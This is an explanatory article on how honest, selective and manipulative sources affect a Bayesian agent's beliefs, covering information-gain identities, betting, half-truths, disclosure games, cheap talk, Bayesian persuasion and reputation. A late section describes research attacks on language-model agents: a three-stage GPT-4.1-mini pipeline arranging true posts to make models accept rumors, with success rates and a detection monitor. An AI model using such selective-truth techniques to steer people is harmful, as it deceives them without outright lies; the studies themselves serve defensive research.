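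An honest source also has to consider both information gain and disturbance when its receiver is unreliable. Braghieri points out that with more than two states, the source can sometimes transmit more meaningful information by being vague, if the receiver would misread a precise message more badly than a vague one. The vague message has a smaller gain but may have a much smaller disturbance.

Missing replies are less dangerous than false ones. Cover and Thomas also analyse a channel that loses some bits but lets the receiver see which ones. If it loses 47% of them, it carries 0.53 bits per use, as much as the liar's replies do. But an agent keeps its prior when a reply is missing, whereas it may act on a lie.

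### Wrong priors and changing rules

The identity assumed a prior that matches the frequency of the states. If the prior, b(x), is wrong, Braghieri's formula has an extra term:

average change = I(X;Y) + D(p(x) ‖ b(x)) − Σ p(y) D(p(x | y) ‖ b(x | y))

The new term is the error in the prior. It has a plus sign because an agent that starts out wrong has more to gain from a good source.

An agent is 90% sure the bridge is open, but the bridge is open on only half of all days. The agent consults the honest traffic website, knowing that the site is right 80% of the time. On average, the reports improve its accuracy by 0.47 bits, compared with 0.28 for an agent with the correct prior. Macdonald and Kemp call the extra 0.19 bits "corrective learning" and show that it equals the divergence between how often each reply comes and how often the agent expected it. The misinformed agent still ends up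 less accurate, averaging −1.27 bits against −0.72, because it started out less accurate.

If the agent's prior is wrong, the last term no longer measures only misreading. In this example the term is 0.55 bits even though the agent understands the website perfectly, and its posteriors are wrong only because its prior was wrong. To measure how much of an agent's error comes from misreading a source, one therefore has to account for the agent's prior.

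A source that changes its rule causes a different problem. Suppose an agent has learned to read the habitual liar in reverse, with 10% trust, and the liar starts telling the truth 90% of the time. The agent now loses 2.0 bits per reply, even though the source is mostly honest. The identity still holds for each period, but the agent's past experience with the source now misleads it.

If the source switches between modes at random and spends half its time in each, even the size of the information gain depends on whether an observer can tell which mode it is in. An observer who can tell gets 0.53 bits from each reply, while one who can't gets no information because the replies are right only half the time overall.

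The agent does worst if the source can observe its trust before choosing a rule. An agent with 90% trust loses 2.32 bits per reply to a source that always lies, and an agent with 10% trust loses the same amount to a source that always tells the truth. Only an agent with 50% trust is sure to avoid a loss, but it can't gain anything either. Braghieri likewise notes that a receiver can always avoid deception by treating messages as noise.

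### Betting on a tip

The same trade-off appears in gambling theory, where gamblers use information to make money. Suppose two horses win equally often, and a bookmaker pays back double the stake on the winner. A gambler bets everything on each race, splitting the money in proportion to each horse's estimated chance of winning. Before each race, a tipster names a horse and is right 70% of the time.

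A gambler who knows this puts 70% of the money on the named horse. Over ten races with seven correct tips, the money grows to about 2.3 times the original amount. A gambler who trusts the tipster 95% puts 95% on the named horse. Each correct tip nearly doubles the money, but each wrong one leaves only a tenth of it. After the same ten races, this gambler has about 9% of the original amount.

These results match the identity exactly. The doubling rate is the average number of times the gambler's money doubles per race, and it is 0.12 for the first gambler and −0.35 for the second. In the preface to *Elements of Information Theory*, Cover and Thomas describe mutual information as the increase in the doubling rate from side information, such as a tip. But the lecture notes *Information Theory* (2013) show that the gambler gets that increase only by betting according to the true probabilities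 given the tip.

For a gambler who bets on other probabilities, Verkes, in *Gambling*, gives the general formula from the same textbook:

doubling rate = D(p ‖ r) − D(p ‖ b)

Here p stands for the true chances, r for the chances implied by the bookmaker's odds, and b for the gambler's bets. The gambler's money grows only if the gambler's probabilities are closer to the truth than the bookmaker's. In an example from Verkes, three horses win with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, but the bookmaker pays three times the stake on any of them, as if they were equally likely to win. A gambler who knows the true chances has a doubling rate of 0.085, or about 6% growth per race.

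The formula becomes the gain and disturbance identity when the bookmaker's odds match the agent's correct prior and the gambler updates on each tip. The first divergence, averaged over the tips, is then the information gain, and the second is the disturbance.

### When bits and payoffs disagree

Few decisions resemble this kind of bet, and a loss in bits needn't mean worse choices. An agent with 95% trust in the 70% website loses 0.35 bits per reply. But if it only has to pick the more likely answer, following the website raises its success rate from 50% to 70%. Its overconfidence does no harm here, because an agent with 70% trust would make the same choice.

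Conversely, an agent can gain information on net and still lose money. Suppose it has 80% trust in the same website, which gives it a net gain of 0.08 bits. After each reply, someone offers it a bet that pays $1 if the reported answer is right and costs $3 if it is wrong. The bet is worth taking only if the answer is at least 75% likely to be right. The agent would have turned the bet down without the reply, but now it accepts and loses 20 cents on average.

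The logarithm also makes the disturbance infinite if the agent completely trusts a source that errs even once in a million replies, because a single false reply leaves the agent giving zero probability to the truth. An infinite value is accurate for a gambler who bets everything, but it greatly exaggerates the harm of most mistakes.

Braghieri's more general formula replaces bits with the payoffs of whatever decision the agent faces:

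value of asking = value to a correct reader + cost of the wrong prior − average cost of misreading

His example is a driver looking for the entrance to a German parking garage. In 80% of garages it's the gate on the right, and choosing correctly is worth 1 point. The signs are worth 0.2 points to a driver who knows the 80% figure and reads German, because they raise the chance of choosing correctly from 80% to 100%. A British driver who expects the entrance on the left would choose correctly only 20% of the time without the signs. If this driver reads German, the signs are worth 0.8 points: the same 0.2, plus 0.6 for correcting the wrong prior. If the British driver instead thinks *Ausfahrt* (exit) means entrance, misreading the signs subtracts a full point, so they are worth −0.2 even though they are honest and perfectly informative.

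Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin asked in 1997 when an agent that misperceives a source can be sure that asking it won't hurt, whatever the decision. For a yes-or-no question with a correct prior, the agent's posteriors must move in the right direction and be no more extreme than the correct ones. For the 70% website, this means trust between 50% and 70%. The identity gives a net gain in bits up to about 86% trust, so a net gain doesn't prove that asking is safe for every decision. If there is a net loss, asking hurts the agent in at least one decision, the bet in which it stakes everything.

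Morris and Shin's theorem also covers questions with more than two answers, and Braghieri restates its conditions in a form that is easier to interpret. He also gives a simpler test. An agent is safe if, after every reply, its posterior lies on the line between its prior and the correct posterior, which means it moves in the right direction and never too far. If any of an agent's posteriors is too extreme to be a mixture of the correct ones, asking leaves the agent worse off in at least one decision.

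## How can a source mislead with true answers?

A source can mislead an agent without stating anything false if it knows more than it reports and chooses what to leave out. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer must say only true things, and points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. A buyer who can't look at the box doesn't find out what else the arguer noticed. A half-truth is a true reply that misleads because of how the source chose it or because the source removed its context.

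### Three successes out of ten

Suppose an agent asks a company whether its new treatment works, and is initially 50% confident that it does. The treatment succeeds in 70% of trials if it works and in 40% if it doesn't. The company shows the agent three successful trials. Each success is 1.75 times as likely if the treatment works as if it doesn't (0.7/0.4). An agent that treats them as the results of three independent trials multiplies its odds by 1.75 three times and becomes 84% confident.

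In fact, the company ran ten trials, and it always shows exactly three successes if it has them. So the agent should consider how often ten trials would include at least three successes. That happens 99.8% of the time if the treatment works and 83.3% of the time if it doesn't. Since the two possibilities started out equally likely, the correct belief is:

P(works | three successes shown) = 0.998 / (0.998 + 0.833) ≈ 55%

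A treatment that doesn't work typically succeeds in four out of ten trials. An agent that saw all ten results would lower its confidence that the treatment works to 13%, but an agent that sees only the three successes the company picks raises its confidence to 84%.

The full record of ten trials would give the agent 0.47 bits of information on average, but the company's rule gives it only 0.08. If the company has fewer than three successes, it shows nothing, and the agent's confidence should fall below 1%. An agent that ignores the selection, and keeps its prior when shown nothing, incurs a disturbance of 0.40 bits, so it loses an average of 0.32 bits by asking, even though the company never lies.

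The right correction depends on how many trials the company ran:

| Trials run | Chance of at least three successes if the treatment works | Chance if it doesn't | Correct belief after seeing three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 6% | 84% |
| 6 | 93% | 46% | 67% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 83% | 55% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 99.6% | 50% |

With enough data to choose from, a source can support almost any conclusion. Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, imagines a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Ten thousand flips will include about a hundred tails, and a source can report only those. If an agent is deciding between this coin and one that lands tails 99% of the time, three reported tails give odds of nearly a million to one in favor of the wrong coin.

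### Hiding facts from an unsuspecting agent

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Deception through Half-Truths*, studied how far an adversary can distort an agent's beliefs just by hiding facts. Their model has two stages of yes-or-no variables. The first-stage variables are independent, each with a known probability of being "yes", and the second-stage variables depend on them. The adversary sees the whole first stage and can hide a limited number of its values. The agent sees the rest and predicts the second stage by Bayes' rule. It doesn't suspect that anyone chose what to hide, so it gives each hidden variable its known probability.

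The adversary may want to move the agent's prediction as far as possible from the one it would make with all the facts, or bring it close to a particular false prediction. Estornell and colleagues prove that in some networks hiding facts is as effective as lying, because the average error approaches the largest possible error as the network grows.

A source can mislead an agent with true answers by withholding others. Suppose a plant has 1,000 valves, each with a 0.69% chance of being open, and will flood tomorrow if any valve is open today. On a typical day about seven are open, so a flood is certain. The operator hides those seven readings and truthfully reports the other 993 valves as closed. The agent assumes each missing valve still has a 0.69% chance of being open, so it estimates the risk of a flood at 4.7%. If it had considered why those seven readings were missing, it might have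 concluded that a flood was likely.

Choosing the best facts to hide can be very hard for the adversary. Estornell and colleagues show this by turning a known hard problem, finding true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, into a problem of what to hide. Every variable in the first stage is true, but the agent is almost certain that any variable it can't see is false, so hiding a variable leads the agent to believe it is false. The adversary wants the agent to predict that the formula will be satisfied, so it has to hide variables in a way that gives the agent a set of values satisfying the formula.

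| How the second stage depends on the first | How hard it is to choose what to hide |
|---|---|
| In any way | No efficient algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation of the best choice, unless P = NP |
| Only through the number of relevant variables that are "yes" | No efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best choice, unless P = NP. If more "yes" values always push the prediction the same way, one method guarantees at least 1/n of the best result, where n is the number of variables |
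| Through a weighted sum | An efficient algorithm finds the best choice, at least when errors simply add up |

P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.

Estornell and colleagues tested the method with the 1/n guarantee against a greedy method, which at each step hides whichever variable helps most. On random networks, the greedy method was highly effective, and taking the better of the two results clearly beat using the guaranteed method alone. On networks built to defeat the greedy method, it eventually did poorly, and the guaranteed method did better.

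The hardness results don't protect the agent much. They describe the worst case, and an adversary can do plenty of harm without finding the best possible choice. In the valve example, the adversary can easily see what to hide.

### When silence counts as bad news

An agent that knows a source is selective can assume that missing facts are unfavorable to the source. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that this assumption forces the source to reveal everything, provided it can prove every true claim (*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, 2019).

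Suppose restaurants get hygiene grades from 1 to 5, all equally common, and can post or withhold their grade but can't forge it. If customers assume that a restaurant with no posted grade is average, they expect a 3, so restaurants with a 4 or 5 post their grades. Customers then realize that the others average only 2, so restaurants with a 3 post theirs too. The rest now average 1.5, so restaurants with a 2 post theirs as well. Only restaurants with a 1 have no reason to post, so customers can infer that a restaurant with no posted grade has a 1. Economists call this unravelling.

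In the same way, an agent that knows the company ran ten trials can count every trial it doesn't see as a failure. Seeing only three successes would then lower its confidence to 4%. A company with seven successes would show all seven, raising the agent's confidence to 86%. Once companies show all their successes, the agent can work out the full record and gets all 0.47 bits.

But this suspicion also assumes a reply rule, which can be wrong. If the company keeps showing three successes however many it has, the correct belief is still 55%, and the suspicious agent, at 4%, errs in the opposite direction.

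Unravelling also fails when the agent isn't sure how much evidence the source has and the source can't prove that it has none. In a 1985 model by Ronald Dye, which *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) describes, the source either reveals the truth or says nothing. Suppose half of all restaurants have never been inspected and can't prove it, but are as clean on average as the rest. Customers who see no grade should now expect about 2.6, because most silent restaurants have nothing to post, so a restaurant with a 1 or 2 can hide among them. Even customers who interpret the silence correctly learn less from it.

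The argument also requires the agent to notice that something is missing, which the agent in the valve example doesn't. The agent must know which conclusion the source favors, or it can't tell what would count as bad news. And the source must choose what to show after seeing the evidence, since a source that commits to a reporting policy in advance has other options.

Even experts don't always read this suspiciously. In medicine, "spin" means reporting that makes a treatment look better than the evidence supports, through selection or exaggeration. According to *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025), about 60% of abstracts in a sample of trials contained spin when the main result wasn't statistically significant. The paper also cites 2014 research on cancer trials, in which spin made clinicians and researchers more likely to rate a treatment as beneficial even though the main result wasn't significant.

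### Can an agent always correct for selection?

The standard Bayesian remedy is to update on the fact that the source reported something, and not just on what it reported. The Monty Hall problem shows the difference. A prize is behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks the first. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens the third door, which is empty. He never opens the contestant's door or the one with the prize, so the second door has a two-thirds chance of hiding it. If the contestant considers only that the third door is empty, the two remaining doors seem equally likely.

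Abram Demski, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, argues that no Bayesian agent can apply this remedy to every source, even if each source's next statement is easy to predict. He makes three assumptions about an agent listening to a speaker:

1. The agent gives some probability to the speaker listing, one after another, any set of statements that a computer program could list.
2. The agent believes that the speaker is honest, so if the speaker claims something, it is certainly true. The speaker can still leave things out.
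3. The agent's beliefs are minimally consistent, so the probabilities of a statement and its negation never add up to more than 100%.

Demski concludes that such an agent's beliefs can't be computable, meaning no program could calculate all of its probabilities. He labels this a theorem or conjecture and sketches a proof.

Suppose the speaker starts listing the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The agent gave this possibility some probability at the start, and each new theorem fits it, so after a finite number of statements the agent considers it more than 50% likely. From then on, the agent is more than 50% confident that the speaker will eventually state any given theorem. Because the agent believes the speaker is honest, it must be more than 50% confident that the theorem is true, even if it has never encountered that theorem. By the third assumption,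 it gives the theorem's negation a probability of less than 50%.

A program that could calculate the agent's beliefs could therefore separate provable statements from disprovable ones by checking whether the agent's belief in each one is above or below 50%. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for every statement.

The problem comes from combining the assumptions. An agent may easily predict the speaker's next statement, but it can't work out everything the speaker will ever say. If it believes the speaker is honest, it must already consider whatever the speaker will eventually say probable, so its beliefs about the world depend on working out all those statements. An agent that is unsure of the speaker's honesty but gives it any nonzero probability has the same problem with its beliefs conditional on honesty.

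One commenter on the post blamed the honesty assumption for covering everything the speaker will ever say. A weaker version, such as trusting only what the speaker says within the next 1,000 steps, could be manageable for an agent whose hypotheses don't try to predict everything. Demski liked the idea but called it a radical departure from the usual Bayesian treatment. He also found it unsatisfying that such an agent couldn't conceive of perfect honesty.

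Another asked why the agent couldn't be wrong about which theorems the speaker would state. The reply was that the leading hypothesis already implies that the speaker will state them, and a Bayesian agent can't believe a hypothesis without immediately believing what it implies.

The most damaging objection was that the result comes from requiring the agent to reason about every output of an endless process, whether or not anyone is filtering the evidence. Demski largely accepted this. He wrote that he had framed the argument around filtered evidence because that topic had confused him, but that as research it would be better presented as a limit on how agents can learn about logic.

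He also admits that he has no practical example in which the standard remedy fails, and the ten-trials calculation shows how easy the remedy can be to apply. His argument rules out a method that works for every source, but an agent can still correct for selection when it knows the source's rule and the rule is simple. Even then, he notes, inferring the causes of reports can take an impractical amount of computation.

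### Language models and true but misleading evidence

Language models make mistakes on much simpler cases than Demski's. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu et al., 2026) tested six open-weight models on 959 multiple-choice questions, such as what a state's minimum wage was on a certain date. Each question came with a true statement that pointed to a wrong answer because it was about the wrong year, place or person. For the minimum wage question, the statement might give the wage a year later. One of the options was "insufficient information".

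On questions that the models had answered correctly without help, the true but irrelevant statement led them to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time. OLMo-2-13B raised this average with a rate of 72.8%, while the other five models averaged 20.6%. A false statement supporting the same wrong answer misled the models 75.4% of the time. When the researchers added a statement of the correct answer, these rates fell to 0.9% for the true statement and 21.0% for the false one. This kind of half-truth therefore depends on withholding the relevant fact from the agent.

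The models often didn't notice the mismatch. When Wang and colleagues asked them separately whether the true statement applied to the question, they correctly said no only 62.4% of the time. Even on questions where they got this right, the statement led them to the wrong answer 20.3% of the time. In *TruthTrap*, Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues (2026) similarly found that models relied on true but misleading hints that they had often misjudged in isolation. The models' answers matched the hints up to 77% of the time.

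Telling the models to use only applicable information roughly halved the share of wrong answers, to 15.1%. But the share of correct answers also fell, from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models chose "insufficient information" far more often. This followed the instruction, since the models were given no applicable information, but it meant they didn't use what they already knew.

A source can mislead more by combining several true facts. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of attack as one in which each fact is true, but together the facts make the reader believe a false explanation more than the true one.

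A larger follow-up, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), tested the method on 14 models, using 1,090 rumors from six news events. One copy of GPT-4.1-mini used true reports to write a story that made a rumor seem plausible. A second copy split the story into short posts, with suggestive details before clarifying ones. A third checked the facts and sent the posts back for revision until the rumor seemed well supported. The posts weren't allowed to present the rumor as an established fact.

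Each agent read the posts and wrote its interpretation before learning what the rumor was. The researchers then asked it whether the posts supported the rumor. In one case, the posts said that the police officer Ahmed Merabet was present when the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo began, and that he later died. The agent concluded that he was the first victim, which neither fact establishes.

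The models accepted between 42.4% and 91.5% of the rumors, and twelve of the fourteen accepted more than 65%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, the newest model tested, had the lowest rate, so these figures may overstate how vulnerable today's best models are. The arrangement of the facts mattered a lot. On the Charlie Hebdo rumors, the full procedure persuaded agents 77.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% when a single prompt produced the posts. Asking two of the models to reason step by step made them accept slightly more rumors.

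Adding more agents didn't solve the problem. When five agents voted, the majority still accepted 60% to 75% of the rumors, depending on the group of models. A judge model that could see the posts and all five reports accepted 58% to 70%. The five agents had all read the same posts, so their agreement added little evidence.

These rates don't measure false beliefs exactly. Some of the rumors were unverified rather than false, and an agent may have already believed a rumor. Some posts also came close to stating the rumor outright. For the rumor that the gunman in an Ottawa shooting was a convert to Islam, the posts included the fact that reports had mentioned a conversion.

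Hu and colleagues also looked for a way to detect the attack. They identified the post in a misleading set that did most to convince the model when shown alone. Removing that post changed the model's verdict from true to false in 15.5% of cases, compared with 4.8% for a random post. But influence doesn't show that a post is misleading, because good evidence is influential too. In invented worlds where the researchers knew all the facts, sound arguments produced much the same pattern of responses as misleading ones, so an alarm based on that pattern would flag both.

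They therefore built a monitor that checks whether any single post, if accurate, would establish the claim. If the posts promote the claim but none would establish it, the monitor warns the agent. Across four models, the monitor raised decision accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points on a mix of rumors and true claims. Part of the gain may come from a new option to answer "uncertain", which counted as correct for rumors. The monitor can also cast doubt on true claims. In the original test set, it found a post that would establish the claim for only 39% of them. Some conclusions follow only from several facts together, and the monitor doesn't combine facts.

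## Why must a manipulative source tell the truth much of the time?

A manipulative source has to tell the truth much of the time because an agent that knows its aims will ignore replies that would be the same whatever the truth, so the source has to put some real information into them. If the agent doesn't know those aims, it will judge the source by its record, and the source has to build a good record before it can exploit that record.

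### Cheap talk

Economists call communication cheap talk if sending a message doesn't directly affect either side's payoff and the receiver can't verify the message. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such messages can still carry information, though less as the two sides' interests diverge.

Suppose a car needs repairs worth anything from $0 to $1,000, with every amount equally likely. The mechanic knows the amount. The owner wants to spend exactly that, but the mechanic wants the owner to spend $100 more. If the owner took the mechanic's figure at face value, the mechanic would add $100 to it. An owner who expected this would subtract $100, so the mechanic would add $200, and so on. The owner therefore can't believe any exact figure.

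The mechanic can still credibly call the repairs "minor" or "major". Suppose "minor" means less than $300, and the owner spends $150 after hearing "minor" and $650 after hearing "major". If the car needs just under $300 of work, the mechanic would like the owner to spend just under $400. That is slightly closer to $150 than to $650, so the mechanic has no reason to exaggerate. The owner gets 0.88 bits of information from the word. If the mechanic wanted the owner to overspend by $250 or more, even these two words would not be credible. The mechanic might as well talk at random, and the owner might as well not listen, an outcome economists call babbling.

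The mechanic loses from this too. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) summarizes Crawford and Sobel's result as showing that the temptation to mislead undermines an expert's credibility and makes communication ineffective. In this example, the mechanic would do better on average by promising to give exact figures, if the owner could rely on the promise.

### Bayesian persuasion

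In 2011, Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out how much a source can gain by committing to a reply rule before it learns the truth, when the agent knows the rule. Their model is known as Bayesian persuasion.

The main example in "Bayesian Persuasion" is a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts anyone whose probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and can choose how to investigate, for example which tests to order and which experts to ask, but must report the result to the judge whatever it is.

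With no investigation, the judge convicts nobody, because 30% is too low. With a perfectly accurate investigation, the judge convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Report "guilty" | Report "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
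| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

Half of the defendants reported as guilty really are guilty. The judge works this out by Bayes' rule:

P(guilty | report "guilty") = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 50%

That is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty.

No other investigation would produce more convictions. The judge's beliefs in the defendant's guilt after the different reports must average to the original 30%, and every conviction requires a belief of at least 50%. If the judge convicted more than 60% of defendants, the average would be above 30%.

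Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method uses the same idea, starting from the payoff the source gets at each belief the agent could hold. For the prosecutor, that payoff is 0 if the belief is below 50% and 1 otherwise. A reply rule splits the agent's prior into several posteriors, and the source receives the average of the payoffs at those posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs. The prosecutor splits the prior of 30% into posteriors of 0%, which occurs 40% of the time, and 50%, which occurs 60% of the time. A source gains from persuasion only if some split gives it a higher average payoff than leaving the agent at its prior.

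The judge's uncertainty falls from 0.88 bits to an average of 0.60, so the prosecutor's reports carry 0.28 bits of information. They cause no disturbance, because the judge knows the reply rule and interprets every report correctly. The prosecutor steers the judge's actions without corrupting the judge's beliefs. The reports match the truth in 70 cases out of 100, but the judge's decisions are no better than they would be without the investigation, because the judge now convicts 30 innocent people instead of freeing 30 guilty ones.

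A judge who misread the same reports would make the same decisions with worse beliefs, so an observer who saw only the verdicts couldn't tell this judge from one who read the reports correctly. If the judge took each report of "guilty" to mean a 90% chance of guilt, the conviction rate would still be 60%. But the disturbance would be 0.44 bits, and the judge would lose an average of 0.16 bits per case.

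A more demanding judge learns more of the truth. If the judge convicted only when at least 90% sure of guilt, the prosecutor could get at most a third of defendants convicted, and to do so would have to choose an investigation that incriminates only about one in 21 innocent defendants. The reports would then carry 0.72 bits of information about guilt.

All of this depends on the prosecutor's commitment. A prosecutor who could see the results first and then report anything would call every defendant guilty, and the judge would stop listening. Pei mentions two cases where the law requires this commitment: prosecutors who must disclose everything their investigations find, and drug companies that must report trial outcomes to the US Food and Drug Administration. Most sources have no such law. But *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence* (Bird and Frug, 2026) shows that a source that only chooses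 which genuine evidence to disclose can sometimes come close to the same maximum over time.

### The least a persuader must reveal

Deori and Kulkarni (2024), in *Informativeness and Trust in Bayesian Persuasion*, calculate a lower bound on the truth in a sender's messages. In their model, the state takes one of several equally likely values. The receiver knows the sender's reply rule and tries to name the true value. The sender's payoff depends on the true value and the one the receiver names.

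They show that any reply rule must satisfy what they call trust constraints. For any two values A and B:

P(receiver names A | A is true) ≥ P(receiver names A | B is true)

A receiver that wants to be right will name A only after a message that is at least as likely under A as under B. Adding up over all such messages gives the inequality. The converse also holds, so the sender can bring about any pattern of right and wrong guesses that satisfies the constraints. The sender's problem is therefore a linear program (maximizing a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities), which computers can solve efficiently. A second linear program gives the smallest number of values the receiver can expect to identify correctly when the sender does as well as possible.

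Deori and Kulkarni illustrate the problem with an influencer who reviews products and earns money from sales. Suppose a third of the products are poor, a third average and a third good. The influencer earns a commission whenever followers think a product is one grade better than it is. Any other mistake by followers costs the influencer money, for instance when they return a poor product they expected to be good.

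The influencer can give poor and average products the same middling score, with average products getting it very slightly more often. Followers then assume every product with that score is average. They correctly identify the average and good products but not the poor ones, so they are right about two products in three.

The influencer can't earn more by misgrading more products. To pass off poor products as average, the influencer must let followers recognize average products at least as often, but passing off average products as good leaves fewer average products to recognize. The most profitable strategies all let followers identify two products in three, however they combine the two kinds of misgrading. Deori and Kulkarni also prove that a sender reveals everything only if its interests match the receiver's completely.

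The bound protects only a receiver that knows the reply rule. Followers who thought the influencer was honest would accept any score, and the influencer could call every poor product average and every average product good. In that situation, the risk that followers will find out is the limit on the source.

### Building credibility and spending it

In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Joel Sobel studied a receiver who doesn't know whether the sender is a friend, who shares the receiver's interests, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. They interact repeatedly over decisions of varying importance, and after each decision the receiver learns whether the message was true. An enemy can gain by telling the truth when little is at stake, because the receiver then comes to think the sender is probably a friend. The enemy lies when the immediate gain is worth more than keeping its credibility. The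 lie exposes it, and the receiver ignores it from then on.

A simple rule for updating trust shows how the costs and benefits build up. Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2022), in *A Reputation Game Simulation*, calculate a speaker's expected honesty from its record:

trust = (honest statements + 1) / (all statements + 2)

Suppose an agent asks a source a series of yes-or-no questions, with yes and no equally likely to be correct, and checks each answer before asking the next question. If the agent initially considers every level of honesty equally likely, Bayes' rule implies that 18 true answers in a row raise its trust in the source from 50% to 95%.

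| True answers so far | Agent's trust | Total gained so far (bits) | Cost of a lie now (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 83% | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 91% | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| 18 | 95% | 13.8 | 3.3 |

If the source lies on the 19th question, the agent loses 3.3 bits. It is still 10.4 bits ahead overall, and it would be ahead after any run of four or more true answers followed by a lie.

But measuring information in bits gives every question equal weight, and the source can choose which one to lie about. Suppose a correct decision is worth $1 on each of the first 18 questions and $100 on the last. An agent that guessed every time would earn $59 on average. The agent that relies on the source earns about $17.50, because it gets nearly all the small decisions right and the large one wrong. Its 95% trust roughly matches the source's overall record of 18 true answers out of 19, but none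 of the earlier questions had this much at stake.

An agent that only counts answers also trusts the source too much after a lie. One lie lowers its trust from 95% to 90%, so the agent would lose another 2.4 bits if the source lied again. Alternatively, the source could bring trust back to 95% with 19 more true answers. Sobel's receiver reacts far more strongly because it assumes that a friend never lies, so a single lie proves that the source is not a friend.

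Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque extended Sobel's model in 1992 to sources whose own information is unreliable, such as financial advisers who tip clients and then trade against them. Because the information is unreliable, a false tip might be an honest mistake. Suppose an honest adviser's information is right 75% of the time, and a dishonest one reverses the same information. A client who is 90% sure that the adviser is honest will still be 75% sure after a wrong tip, and one correct tip restores the 90%. A dishonest adviser can therefore manipulate clients repeatedly without being exposed, as long as enough of the tips turn out to be right.

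Pei shows that an ordinary dishonest source can sometimes do as well in this way as the prosecutor who commits in advance. In the model, a patient sender advises a series of receivers, each of whom sees all the past advice and how it turned out. Suppose the sender recommends products, 30% of which are good, and receivers buy whenever a product has at least a 50% chance of being good. The sender wants every receiver to buy, but also dislikes lying, and only the sender knows how much.

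Pei gives a formula for the sender's best long-run result. A sender with no qualms about lying can sell to 30% of receivers if they know this, the same share it would get by always telling the truth. If receivers think that lying might take away as much as half of the sender's gain from a sale, the figure rises to 49%. As the largest loss they consider possible approaches the full gain, the figure approaches 60%, the prosecutor's conviction rate.

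The sender reaches these rates by repeatedly using up its reputation and rebuilding it. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, even the sender most averse to lying sometimes lies, so a lie lowers a sender's reputation without destroying it. Senders less averse to lying can pass for more averse ones, but they would give themselves away if they lied all the time.

The possibility of very honest senders can make manipulation harder. Some senders may lose slightly more by lying than they gain. If receivers think the sender might be someone who would lose far more, these mildly honest senders can benefit from imitating that person, so they lie less. A dishonest sender then has fewer chances to lie without standing out.

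### Whether the agent eventually learns the truth

A long record doesn't always expose a manipulator. *Learning Manipulation Through Information Dissemination* (Keppo, Kim and Zhang) studies a firm that can pay to send the public possibly biased information about something that affects its profits, such as product quality. At each step, the firm chooses how much information to send and what it contains, and the public updates by Bayes' rule. The paper derives an exact formula for the firm's most profitable policy. In an extended version where the public also relies on reviews, the public learns the truth in the long run despite the manipulation.

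Without an independent check like reviews, even an endless series of messages may not be enough. In *Bayesian Doublespeak*, Cheng and Hsiaw (2023) consider a sender who observes many pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question and sends a message about each. For example, a doctor might tell patients about a long series of studies on whether a drug works, each with a 75% chance of pointing to the right answer. The patients don't know whether the doctor is honest or works for the manufacturer.

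Suppose that when a drug works, an honest doctor reports favorable results 75% of the time. A doctor who wants patients to take the drug whether or not it works can invent results in the same proportion. This doctor has to report unfavorable results a quarter of the time, because no honest doctor would have only favorable ones. Cheng and Hsiaw call this a mimicking equilibrium. If patients start out 80% sure that the doctor is honest and 50% sure that the drug works, no number of reports in this proportion can make them more than 83% sure that it works.

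In a mirroring equilibrium, the dishonest sender wants the agent to get the answer wrong and reverses every piece of evidence. When 75% of the messages are favorable, either the sender is honest and the answer is yes, or the sender is dishonest and the answer is no. More messages can't separate these cases. The agent's final belief depends on what it thought at the start:

P(yes | 75% favorable) = h × y / [h × y + (1 − h) × (1 − y)]

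Here h is the prior probability that the sender is honest, and y is the prior probability that the answer is yes. If h is 80% and y is 50%, the agent ends up 80% sure of "yes". If h is still 80% but y is 10%, the agent ends up only 31% sure, even if the sender is in fact honest. With even odds on the answer, the endless series gives the agent 0.28 bits of information, the same as a single report from the traffic website that is right 80% of the time. Cheng and Hsiaw (2022), in an earlier version of *Bayesian Doublespeak*, make the general point that the outcomes are the same as if a sender who knew the truth had sent one message.

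Receivers can eventually learn the truth from any sender only if no possible type of sender sends pure noise and no type produces the same proportion of messages that another type would produce in the opposite state. Many clumsier ways of distorting the evidence therefore fail in the long run. For example, a sender who reversed only some of the evidence, and so reported 60% favorable results in one state and 40% in the other, would reveal the distortion and let receivers work out the true state.

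Giving receivers the option to pay for a fact-check doesn't make senders more honest, because only some receivers find it worth the cost and senders still gain from misleading the rest. Some receivers also pay for checks they didn't need, so the option could leave receivers better or worse off overall. If senders care directly about seeming honest, fewer of them will report the opposite of their evidence. But some who stop won't become truthful, which results in babbling.

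The 2022 version also points out that receivers can do worse than if they had ignored every message. This happens when dishonest senders are common enough. It also requires some receivers to have wrong beliefs about the sender, because an agent with correct beliefs can't lose on average by listening. A policymaker who expects unlimited messages to mislead people may therefore do best to limit how many times the sender can speak.

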